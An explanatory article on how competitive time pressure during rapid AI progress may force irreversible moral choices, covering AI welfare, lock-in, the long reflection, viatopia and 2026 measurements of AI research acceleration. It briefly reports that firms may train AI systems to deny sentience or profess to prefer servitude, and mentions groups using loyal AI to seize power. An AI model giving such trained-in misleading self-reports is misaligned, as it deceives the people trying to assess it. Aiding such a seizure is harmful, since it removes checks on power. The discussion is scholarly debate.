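# Moral deliberation under competitive time pressure in the transition to advanced AI

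## What the worry is and the ideas it rests on

Moral deliberation under competitive time pressure is the problem of working out what is right while rivals move fast and the result may be permanent. Several philosophers and AI researchers expect this problem to be acute for firms and governments during the transition to advanced AI. The systems that speed up research will also raise unsettled moral questions, such as which minds matter morally and who may claim the resources of space. People disagree about how serious the problem is, and even more about what to do.

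In a hypothetical case, a firm has trained a system that talks, plans and remembers, and that may be conscious. The firm has three weeks to decide whether to run several million copies of it as paid labour. A rival will launch a comparable system at the end of the month, and customers who sign with the rival will be expensive to win back. Some of the firm's researchers think the copies could suffer, while others think the idea is confused.

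Nobody outside the firm could settle the matter either. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that we do not know the criteria for consciousness in biological or non-biological beings, so companies will probably build vast numbers of AIs without knowing whether any of them feel anything. Asking the system would not help much, because its answer could reflect the firm's incentives rather than the truth. Customers want companions and assistants that seem human, so firms have a reason to build systems that act as if they had feelings. But firms also have a reason to train systems to deny being sentient, or to say they prefer servitude, to avoid awkward questions.

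Even with a full science of consciousness, the firm would face ethical puzzles, such as whether switching off a copy counts as death if the firm can restore it tomorrow with its memories intact, and how much weight to give the interests of a thousand nearly identical copies. Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a longtime writer on AI and philosophy, argues in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, that solving AI welfare may depend on a good understanding of consciousness. He includes it in a list of problems, at least one of which he thinks probably needs a pause in AI development lasting decades, far longer than the three weeks the firm has.

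The case combines a short deadline, a rival and a result that may be permanent, and each does a different kind of damage. Suppose first that the firm had thirty years instead of three weeks. It could fund research, legislatures could hold hearings, and everyone could learn from small trials. The rival would still be there at the end, but by then both firms might be subject to a carefully considered law.

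If the firm again has three weeks but no rival, the deadline is mostly its own, and it can move the deadline by giving up some revenue. With a rival, the firm loses its position if it waits, and waiting may not even protect the minds in question, since the rival will run millions of its own anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as a selection effect that favours the least scrupulous, and say the more scrupulous also tend to lower their standards to keep up.

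Finally, if either firm could easily stop later, launching would be closer to an experiment, even with the deadline and the rival. In practice, stopping would be hard a year after launch, because there would be contracts, attached users, businesses built on the copies' labour and an industry with lobbyists. If the copies did suffer, nothing could undo what they had already gone through. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the copies' possible situation with that of factory-farmed chickens, which have no say in being bred for rapid growth. Legislatures could ban factory farming, but few people expect them to.

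The full worry depends on time pressure, competition and irreversibility occurring together. A rushed decision is much less serious if people can reverse it, and a permanent decision at least gives them a fair chance to choose wisely if they can take their time. The proposed remedies differ so much because they address different conditions. Some people want to allow more time, others want to restrain the rivals, and others want to keep the results provisional.

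### The terms

*Moral deliberation* means people thinking and arguing, alone and together, about what is valuable or right before they act. The firm's staff would be deliberating if they spent their three weeks working out what would count as evidence of suffering, but not if they spent the time wording the press release.

A *philosophically loaded decision* is a choice whose right answer depends on an unsettled philosophical question, for instance whether the firm may delete a copy that asks to keep running. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) helps explain the particular way haste harms such decisions. Dai describes philosophy as what people do with questions for which they have no established method. A proof settles a mathematical dispute, perhaps after a round or two of fixing mistakes, but there may be no number of rounds that is sure to settle a philosophical one. He compares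 philosophy to a computer that can keep revising its output forever, so that even when the right answer is on the screen, an onlooker cannot tell whether it is final. The firm's ethicists would therefore have no idea how much work was left, whereas an engineering team three weeks into a job usually has some.

Some readers disputed this picture. One replied that philosophers are good at posing questions and dividing them into parts for the sciences to answer, but poor at answering them. If so, scientists may one day take over the question of consciousness from philosophers, but that would also take longer than three weeks.

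An *irreversible choice* is one that later people would find impossible or prohibitively difficult to undo. Sending self-replicating probes to claim other star systems may be such a choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a settled system would be comparatively easy to defend, so the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. *Lock-in* is the state in which nobody can any longer change, in practice, some value, institution or distribution of power. A regime whose soldiers and police were all AI systems permanently loyal to it would have reached that state. An irreversible choice can cause lock-in, but so can a long series of small steps, none of which seemed final to the people who took them.

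An *intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI does most research, including research on AI, and technical progress becomes many times faster. For example, a decade might bring the inventions one would otherwise expect from a century. The acceleration would come from a loop in which AI improves the software that makes AI, and the better AI then improves it again. Progress speeds up if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance. If it yields less, each round of improvement is smaller than the last and the acceleration fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of a self-accelerating loop at roughly even. They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not in any case, since growing computing power would also multiply the research that AI can do.

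The philosopher Toby Ord is less sure. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he says that progress could level off because of rising complexity or fundamental limits, even after AI can replace the full range of human research skills. He still expects a temporary acceleration to be dangerous. The worry about deliberation does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because a single bad month would be enough to cause the problem for the firm in the example.

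*Superintelligence* is AI that far surpasses the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. It would argue better than any lawyer, plan better than any general and do better physics than any physicist, so a program that only beats every grandmaster at chess does not qualify.

### Why obedient AI does not remove the worry

Much of the work on AI safety aims at *aligned* AI, which here means AI that does what its operators intend. Alignment in this sense does not correct the operators' moral mistakes. If the firm intends to run millions of copies of its system and is wrong about what those copies feel, a perfectly aligned system will still run in millions of copies. Alignment may even make things worse, because human staff who receive a vile order sometimes refuse it, leak it or delay carrying it out, and an aligned system would not. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about dictators,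 who today depend on supporters who can desert them but would not if loyal AI ran the army and the bureaucracy.

History gives reason to worry that the operators' moral views are badly mistaken. In an interview excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant, morally serious, and ahead of his time on many questions, yet believed slavery was justified because some people's good lives required it. An obedient superintelligence serving Aristotle would have defended slavery with better arguments than he had. MacAskill infers that people today probably hold views that their descendants will find just as appalling, and cannot tell which ones.

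The philosophers Michael Dale and Bradford Saad approach the same doubt from biology in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped at least some human values in a way that undermines our grounds for trusting them. Dale and Saad argue that anyone who hopes to solve the alignment problem has to deal with these arguments, whichever of a wide range of ethical positions they hold. If the arguments succeed even in part, it is doubtful whether an AI should be aligned with its operators' values, even when the operators are sincere and well informed.

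MacAskill also considers a world where "lapdog AIs" run the economy and people simply tell them to find out what is right and do it. He has some sympathy for the view that there are moral facts to find, but he calls handing over the question this way reckless. It would close off every other option at once. He would instead have AI systems supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of moral experience while people make the judgements, with any transfer of authority coming gradually.

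A more modest plan is to keep AI obedient and use it as an adviser, leaving the hard questions until it is capable enough to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for many problems, but object that others could arise too early. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a government or a company, and would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. New treaties and institutions can take years to negotiate, even with good advice. Leaders also may not want good advice, since officials can already consult impartial experts but often choose advisers for loyalty and shared ideology.

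Rohin Shah and Dai debated whether obedience is enough in the comments on Dai's *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019). Shah, who was then writing a newsletter on alignment research, said he was most optimistic about obedient AI because, if enough of its overseers care about getting the philosophy right, they will eventually do so with its help. Dai doubted this for several reasons. If AI firms compete for customers, their systems will obey the customers, who then also have to care about philosophy. If the systems obey the firms instead, the firms hold tremendous power, which corrupts them. In a fast-moving world, an obedient system also has to keep asking its overseer about unfamiliar matters, and the questions can distort the overseer's values.

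Shah replied that these problems exist without AI, and that an obedient system could hold back risky questions until it and its overseer had worked out which ones were safe. He granted that Dai's points counted against his original optimism, and retreated to the weaker claim that obedience was the most promising approach to work on. Dai did not accept that claim either.

Dai and Shah's disagreement depended mainly on whether AI will widen the gap between technical and philosophical progress. Dai expected it to, partly because the market pays for technical ability. Shah suspected that the gap might narrow, because humans are barely capable of philosophy and so leave more room for improvement, but he called his intuitions fragile and probably wrong. That question is still open. Dai has the stronger argument on the narrower point, because Shah's hope depends on overseers who care about the right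 things and have time to think about them, and an obedient AI would not by itself give them the right concerns or the time. Shah remarked that this seemed to be a question more about humans than about AI.

### Where the idea came from

Dai had been making his argument for years before he gave it its own post in February 2019. He claimed that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions. At first he saw only three ways to get them. People could solve the problems in advance and build the answers into AI, understand philosophical reasoning well enough to program it, or have AI learn that reasoning from humans. Others had since suggested stopping technical progress for a very long period of thought, or relying on obedient AI to protect users who care about philosophy until they work out the answers. Dai thought something was likely to go wrong with every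 approach, given competitive pressure, the difficulty of coordination and the weakness of human judgement.

A commenter, William_S, asked whether a pretty good future, rather than the best possible one, needs so much philosophy. Dai conceded there was a significant chance that it doesn't and that humanity will be lucky. But he did not want to rely on that, and he guessed that the philosophical work was fairly likely to take at least a hundred years.

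Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) emphasized permanence. It argued that human power has grown enormously while human wisdom has grown falteringly, if at all, and that this gap exposes humanity to mistakes from which it could never recover. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the book, Ord pictured humanity's potential as a vast cloud of possible futures. Extinction would shrink the cloud to almost nothing, but so would getting permanently stuck in a bad political or economic system, even with everyone still alive. He proposed securing humanity's safety first and then undertaking a "long reflection" before making any grand commitments, which built on a proposal MacAskill had already made in interviews.

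In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that deliberation helps people become who they want to be, while competition pushes them to become whoever can win and to hand their affairs to whatever AI is available first. He hoped for "decoupling", an arrangement in which the outcome of deliberation does not depend on who is ahead in the competition. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that an intelligence explosion would pack many such decisions into a few years and that people should start preparing before it begins.

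Dai no longer thinks that time is the main thing missing. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (July 2026), he objected that talk of a long reflection suggests humans merely need longer to think. He thinks the deeper problem is that humans are themselves unsafe as builders and overseers of powerful AI, and as the standard for its values.

People have reached very different conclusions about this worry. Some hold that competition will force the moral choices early, whatever anyone would prefer, because the choices arrive along with the technology. Ord and MacAskill want humanity to put off whatever it cannot undo until it has had a long time to think. Others reply that rivals cannot wait, since a cautious actor who does so only leaves the decision to a less cautious one. Another objection is that a long delay would itself do harm, because people would miss out on the benefits of faster progress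 and things may go wrong in the meantime. Christiano would let AI systems do the competing so that people can deliberate at their own pace. Some would use AI to speed up moral reflection, hoping that it can keep up with the machines.

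## The case that competition will force moral choices early

The argument that competition will force moral choices early does not depend on anyone being wicked. Every firm and government involved may sincerely want to think first. It goes like this:

1. AI speeds up events, so new technologies and the decisions they raise arrive faster.
2. Human thought and human institutions do not speed up by the same amount.
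3. Rivals gain by acting first, so anyone who stops to think loses ground.
4. Nobody can undo some of these early actions.
5. Therefore competitors will make some moral choices in haste or by default, and the results will last.

People choose by default when they act without noticing that there is a choice to make. The firm in the earlier example would choose by default if it launched its millions of possibly conscious workers because nobody had raised the question of their welfare. It would choose in haste if somebody raised the question but the firm discussed it for only an hour before the launch.

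The conclusion also requires that at least one action be profitable early, permanent and morally difficult. Otherwise, the actions that are both profitable and permanent might all be morally trivial, and the hard moral questions might concern things that nobody is in a hurry to do. Creating a possibly conscious workforce would meet all three conditions, and claiming another star system may as well.

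### Why events might speed up

The case for faster events starts with the growth of research effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort worldwide is growing by less than 5% a year. They estimate that once AI does about as much research as people do, its contribution will grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends hold.

That figure is the product of two trends. Each year, AI companies expand their hardware for running models by a factor of roughly 2.5, and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these let the companies run about 25 times as many AI researchers as the year before. Prices provide some evidence for the second trend. In late 2022, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that language models process), and by early 2025 a better model cost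 about four cents per million.

AI's growth has a much larger effect on total research once AI contributes as much as human researchers do. Suppose each group contributes one unit of research, and over the next year the human contribution grows by 4% while AI's grows 25-fold. The total rises from 2 units to about 26. If AI had started at a hundredth of the human contribution, the same growth rates would have raised the total by little more than a quarter. The acceleration could therefore look modest for years and then become enormous within one or two.

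The estimate may be too low, because it treats next year's AI researchers as more numerous but no smarter. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that improvements made after a model's main training could raise the rate to 75-fold. But they also expect some of the underlying trends to weaken. For example, they expect the effective computing power behind the largest training runs to grow about fivefold a year over the coming decade, down from more than tenfold when they wrote. And 25 times the effort would not mean 25 times the discoveries, because fields differ in how much they depend on slow experiments. Mathematics can advance about as fast as researchers can think, while researchers running a drug trial still have to wait to see whether the patients recover.

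### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold acceleration by replaying the century from 1925 to 2025 in a decade. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. Thirty newly independent states form within a year.

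Taken literally, this replay would be harmless. If everything ran ten times faster, physicists, generals and diplomats would also think, talk and sleep ten times faster. They could think just as much between the discovery of fission and the bomb as people did in the real century, and history would take the same course.

Faster events are a problem if people don't speed up too. Suppose people have *h* hours a year for careful thought and face *d* serious decisions, so that each decision gets *h*/*d* hours. If both numbers rise tenfold, the time per decision stays the same, but if only *d* does, each decision gets a tenth of the thought it got before. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent case in which the century keeps its ordinary length but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have to make sense of antibiotics, television and nuclear weapons,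 and run their governments, in that time.

The century also produced moral ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse list the spread of universal human rights, decolonisation, animal rights and two waves of feminism alongside jet aircraft and the digital computer. If the century were replayed with only technology sped up, the moral movements would presumably lag behind the jets and computers, because moral ideas spread partly through people arguing with their neighbours and through one generation replacing another. Industrial farming could then expand worldwide before there was much of a movement against it.

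Mandatory waiting periods also slow institutions down. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may help explain why a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. If events moved ten times faster, as much would happen in those 15 days as now happens in 150. A legislature can change rules like this one, but some institutional slowness comes from limits it can't change, such as how fast its own members read.

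MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that human decision-making would struggle to keep up with fast progress. This step of the argument requires only that claim, and they are careful not to say that fast progress is worse overall than slow progress.

Moral questions may take time to settle even if moral philosophy is among the first fields that AI accelerates. Early acceleration is plausible because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains where researchers can advance by reasoning alone, and ethics needs no laboratory equipment. But philosophy still has no established method, as Dai pointed out. Even if an AI system produced the right answer about consciousness tomorrow, people would still have to understand it, argue about it and decide whether to believe it.

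### The pace in late 2026

By late 2026 there was direct evidence of a speed-up, though one much smaller than tenfold. Staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

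According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined index of AI tests had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is very uncertain, since other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. As Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out, METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

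If the pace of AI progress has doubled, the researchers behind it have probably sped up by much more, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's rough estimate is that doubling the overall pace takes ten times the labour.

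Cotra compares this to a time warp in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold, though self-reports are weak evidence. If she is even roughly right, the uneven acceleration in the thought experiment already exists inside one company, whose researchers do ten days of work for every day available to the legislators and ethicists who might want a say in the results.

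Others doubt how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a firm whose researchers suddenly have more ideas to test has a strong incentive to add computing power for testing them. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Once he counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. This makes little difference to anyone who is short of time now, because a doubling of the pace leaves them equally little time whatever caused it. The cause matters more for what comes next, since regulators could restrict chips to slow a process that depends on ever more of them.

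In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) writes that the assessment made him much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He thinks the doubling refutes economists who thought a shortage of computing power for experiments would block any large speed-up. The shortage could still start to matter later.

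Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. The next month, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to design, train and debug its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Hamza Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) adds that the lab released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim that this process runs on its own.

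Both statements could be true. AI can help a great deal at several stages of building a model while the slowest stage still limits the overall pace. The four models were also variants of a single generation, so their quick release does not imply four advances in the technology. An executive with new products to sell also has a reason to stress progress, just as a company writing a safety report has a reason to stress control. METR's finding deserves more weight than either statement, although readers have to take much of it on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

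Even a doubling in the pace of AI progress strains oversight. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. If its central estimate is right, Anthropic's models improved in that time as much as they once would have in thirty-two weeks.

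METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and the question of whether a system can suffer is much less well specified. If AI mainly speeds up work with clear answers, doubling that work could leave moral understanding further behind than doubling everything would. This is only a suspicion, because nobody has measured the pace of moral philosophy in the same way.

### How competition selects against scruple

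A shortage of thinking time would do little harm if everyone could pause until they had finished deliberating. The usual explanation of why they cannot is a race between two players who each fear what the other will do. But selection for the least scrupulous competitors can also lower moral standards across a whole industry, even if none of them fears the others.

Suppose there are ten AI firms of equal size. Nine refuse to run possibly conscious systems without expensive safeguards, and they grow by 50% a year. The tenth skips the safeguards and doubles in size every year. It makes up about 32% of the industry after five years and about 66% after ten. The industry's typical standard has fallen, though no firm has changed its mind, because the firm with the lowest standard grew fastest.

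In practice, the other nine would face pressure to copy the tenth. Their investors would ask why they were losing market share, and some of their customers would leave for a cheaper service. A manager who dropped one of five safeguards could truthfully tell herself that her firm was still better than the tenth, and the next year she could drop another. Such imitation can happen much faster than one firm can outgrow the rest, and it removes the scrupulous firms that might have lobbied for a law.

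Faster growth makes the problem worse. At ten times the speed, the tenth firm would reach two thirds of the industry in one year instead of ten, and a legislature that took two years to pass a bill would act only after the firm had passed that share.

But competition selects only against moral restraint that is both costly and voluntary. Some scruples pay for themselves by attracting good staff, preventing lawsuits or reassuring customers. The law imposes others on every firm, so all bear the same cost. Many of the scruples at issue here are costly and voluntary, since legislatures have rarely settled what people owe to an AI system.

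There is little direct evidence that this is happening in AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (a published account of a model's abilities and safety tests), apparently breaking promises to the US government and international bodies. We would expect such lapses if competition erodes standards, but companies also miss deadlines for more ordinary reasons.

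Anthropic's redactions are further evidence of how much a firm values its lead. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. It may have been right, since publishing the details could have made everyone faster. But the public now knows less about the pace of AI progress than it would if Anthropic had no rivals, and people need that knowledge to deliberate well about the pace.

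Competition can also force an early decision about what is valuable. If several AI systems, each acting for a different firm or state, are competing for resources, each needs a working answer early on to know which resources are worth acquiring. Energy and computing hardware are worth a great deal if the best future contains as many happy minds as possible, whereas if it contains mostly untouched wilderness, claiming territory and leaving it alone may be better.

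An actor with a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all others, could postpone moral questions. Actors without one need quick answers, or provisional answers that they keep revising. The time available for thought can therefore jump from very little to a great deal when an actor gains such a lead, at least for that actor.

One reply is that energy, money and computing power are useful for almost any purpose, so competitors could gather them first and decide later what to do with them. This would remove much of the pressure to make moral choices early, as long as gathering the resources did no moral harm. A firm that earned its money by running millions of suffering minds could not put that right by spending the money wisely.

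### The weakest premise

The claim that rivals gain by acting first is the weakest part of the argument. Measurements support the claim about speed, and the conclusion requires only moderate acceleration, not an intelligence explosion. Human brains are not getting faster, although AI advice may help people do more with the time they have. The claim about permanence requires only one irreversible choice, and no law can undo suffering that has already happened.

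The advantage of moving first is harder to establish because it has to hold for the morally loaded action itself. A firm that gains a lot by being first to sell a better programming assistant may gain little by being first to delete AI copies that ask to keep running. Likewise, a state may gain little by launching a probe this year on a voyage of many decades. In each case, somebody would have to show that a delay long enough for serious thought would harm the actor more than it could bear, and pointing out that AI is generally competitive is not enough to show that.

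The advantage also depends on rules, which people can change. If every AI firm faced the same enforced limit on running possibly conscious copies, none would lose customers to the others by obeying it, however fast the technology advanced.

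## The case for postponing irreversible choices

If new rules could stop rivals from gaining an advantage by rushing, people would still have to decide how to use the time. Ord and MacAskill want humanity to work out what is worth doing before it does anything irreversible. People who wait lose some time if their original view turns out to be right, but acting on it immediately may permanently spoil the future if it turns out to be wrong.

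### The long reflection

MacAskill described the idea in two 2018 interviews, which MichaelA excerpts. Humanity would first cut the risk of extinction almost to zero. Then perhaps ten billion people would spend 10,000 years debating what is valuable, without settling the stars or committing civilisation to one particular form. In the second interview he suggested a million years. He compared this to choosing a career, which deserves at least a few minutes' thought. For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is equivalent to seven hours of an eighty-year life.

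MacAskill wanted people to lock in as little as possible for now, including any single method of doing ethics. They could still pursue things that look good on almost any moral view, such as more empathy and a better understanding of the world. He hoped that people with different values would find a goal they could all support. If they could not, part of civilisation might devote itself to art and ordinary flourishing and another part to pure bliss. He also considered giving each of ten billion people an equal share of the universe and letting them trade. He thought this would turn out fairly well, but if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it.

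Ord made the long reflection the second of three phases. It comes after "existential security", a state in which the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, and before humanity sets about achieving its potential. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces his stated aim of reaching a final answer to the question of what kind of future is best. This could be the true answer, if moral questions have true answers, or the one people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If convergence proved impossible, Ord would look for the future that best reconciled the remaining views. He guessed that this would be worth spending centuries or more on. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects other estimates, which run to tens of thousands of years and beyond.

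Ord expected ordinary life to continue, on the model of the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries. People could act boldly without having the final answer, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their goal before each step that might fix a large part of the future.

Ord suggested minimising lock-in as a guiding principle, but one of the options this would keep open is humanity's own extinction, which would close off all the others. His answer was to make such options slow to choose, or to require a large supermajority, as constitutions do for amendments. Even a society that wanted to keep everything open would therefore have to make a few things very hard to change.

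### Before superintelligence or after

The early statements left it unclear whether the long reflection would come before or after superintelligence. In 2026 Dai asked Ord about this in the comments on Dai's post about the Long Self-Correction. Ord replied that he had meant before, and that he thought MacAskill had too. People don't have to risk building superintelligence in order to think. They could instead develop narrower and safer tools, and Ord gave Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica as examples.

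Ord would have the long reflection delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or the spread of humanity through the galaxy. New vaccines and faster trains would presumably arrive as usual. Even the radical steps could go ahead once people were sure that the risk was low, had found a low-risk version, or had concluded that the risk was unavoidable. Ord rejected the idea that the long reflection would ban all new technology until somebody proved it safe, a version he said critics such as the economist Robin Hanson had attacked.

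He also doesn't want a formal structure for moral thinking. He thinks philosophy, politics, civil society and religion have brought dramatic moral improvements over thousands of years with nobody in charge, often when very few people were free to think about such things. He wants that messy process to continue, and worries that formalising it could make it more likely to get stuck. But even if the thinking stayed informal, the delay would need a formal arrangement, because somebody would have to stop people from taking the radical steps.

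MacAskill's 2018 remarks fit this clarification less well than Ord remembers. He spoke of a humanity with vastly more intelligence than it has now, and he agreed when an interviewer put the technical work on superintelligence before the long period of philosophy. The order matters greatly in practice, because reflecting first would require every rival to refrain from building what may be the most valuable technology in history. Reflecting afterwards would require whoever controls superintelligence to be willing to wait, and humanity would already have taken the gamble that Ord wants to avoid.

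### Dai's Long Self-Correction

Dai also wants to wait, but doubts that people as they are would use the time well. In July 2026 he listed eight human flaws. He argues that people have no workable moral framework, since the main ethical theories all have serious problems. He also argues that they are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy and don't notice it. His examples are the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the early years of MIRI, an AI safety organisation. He thinks both tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own competence for granted.

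Other flaws on the list concern motives. Dai thinks morality in practice is a kind of status game that in most places penalises careful philosophy. People want power and rank, but rarely mention this when they discuss how to make the future go well. Flattery, hero worship and plausible arguments easily mislead them. They also don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to repair these faults. And because they underestimate how the faults interlock, they trust partial fixes such as obedient AI too much.

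More time to think does not by itself fix problems like these. Someone who chooses her moral beliefs to impress her friends could keep doing so for a thousand years, and if her friends are impressed, she may become more certain of those beliefs. AI advisers might not help her either, as Dai picked flaws like hers because they seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. He therefore proposes a long process of repair, which he says may fail. He is hopeful mainly because humans seem to have made progress on these problems over a very long time, for reasons he finds mysterious. He thinks they should preserve the conditions in which that happened and give nobody the power to derail it.

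One commenter replied that FTX looked like a case of fraud and bad incentives rather than philosophical overconfidence, and suspected that societies have good reason to give philosophers low status, because a culture that honoured theorists above everyone else would get little done. Another asked how anyone would know when humans had become safe, and suspected that the answer was never. Dai's proposal does lack a test for when the process has finished, and it is hard to ask the world to give up a technology until a condition is met if nobody can say what the condition is.

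Ord told Dai that he would endorse both ideas and saw them as parts of the same thing. He was not fully convinced about the flaws, partly because he was unsure how to make "humans are bad at philosophy" a meaningful statement. He also wanted people to use the time to learn what science and technology can achieve and what that would take, since a route that looks attractive now may involve an irreversible step.

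Ord and Dai differ most clearly over when humanity becomes safe. Ord wants people to deal with current dangers and build good defences against future ones before they settle down to reflect. Dai thinks humanity will be secure only once the correction is largely finished, because until then the people reflecting are themselves a danger. They might drift irreversibly towards bad values, or decide too early, out of shared overconfidence, that they have thought enough.

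Ord granted that Dai could be right about these traps, and that it is a simplification to speak of removing every trap before reflection starts. But he expected the traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn about them and avoid them. This is a reasonable answer for a bad ideology that spreads over several generations, but a weaker one for shared overconfidence, because overconfident people are the least likely to notice the trap. If Dai is right, the dangerous period lasts nearly as long as the reflection does.

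### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers a broader idea that does not depend on stopping before superintelligence. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he uses the title word for a society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, even though its members do not yet know what that future is. He compares its position to that of a teenager who does not know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open.

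MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but later generations have found most such ideals appalling. "Protopians", a term from the futurist Kevin Kelly, fix the most urgent problem and then the next one. MacAskill sees a lot in favour of this, but during the transition to superintelligence many huge problems will arrive together, and people will need a way to rank them. They may have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser first, and they can't make that choice just by resolving to fix urgent problems.

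A viatopia would have things useful to a society whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It would also keep many futures possible and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win over time. MacAskill calls the list provisional. The long reflection would be one form of viatopia.

The title of Forethought's newsletter version of the essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, places viatopia after superintelligence. This makes viatopia easier to reconcile with a race, since nobody has to refrain from building superintelligence. But it postpones only the choice of a final destination. A plan for the society that comes afterwards gives no extra time to a firm that must decide this month whether to run millions of possibly conscious AI workers, or to developers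 choosing the values of the first superintelligent systems.

### What a delay costs in galaxies

Waiting has a downside even if nothing goes wrong, because the accelerating expansion of space keeps carrying distant galaxies beyond the reach of anything that sets out from here, even at the speed of light. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the loss at about one part in five billion a year. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) contains the figures needed to check this.

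The region we could still affect is a sphere with a radius of 16.5 billion light years. The radius shrinks by about one light year every year, on a scale that allows for the stretching of space. Volume varies with the cube of the radius, so for small changes the fraction of volume lost is three times the fraction of radius lost:

3 × (1 / 16.5 billion) = 1 / 5.5 billion

Ord's published figure is therefore correct after rounding. He also estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach and that about three become unreachable each year, which gives a similar rate of one in 6.7 billion. The losses from longer delays, using the more exact figure of one in 5.5 billion, are as follows.

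| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Number of galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 in 5.5 billion | 3 or 4 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5.5 million (0.00002%) | about 3,600 |
| 10 million years | 1 in 550 (0.18%) | about 36 million |

Thirty-six million galaxies is an enormous loss in absolute terms. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates that each second of delay in settling just our local supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives, even if all of them are biological.

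The size of the future does not affect whether a delay is worthwhile, because it scales the loss and the gain equally. If the whole future is worth *V*, a delay of 1,000 years loses *V* divided by 5.5 million. If the delay also makes the future one per cent better, it gains *V* divided by 100, which is 55,000 times as much. Ord concludes that even millions of years of waiting would be worth it if they perceptibly improved humanity's chance of success or the quality of what it achieved. Bostrom had similarly concluded that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

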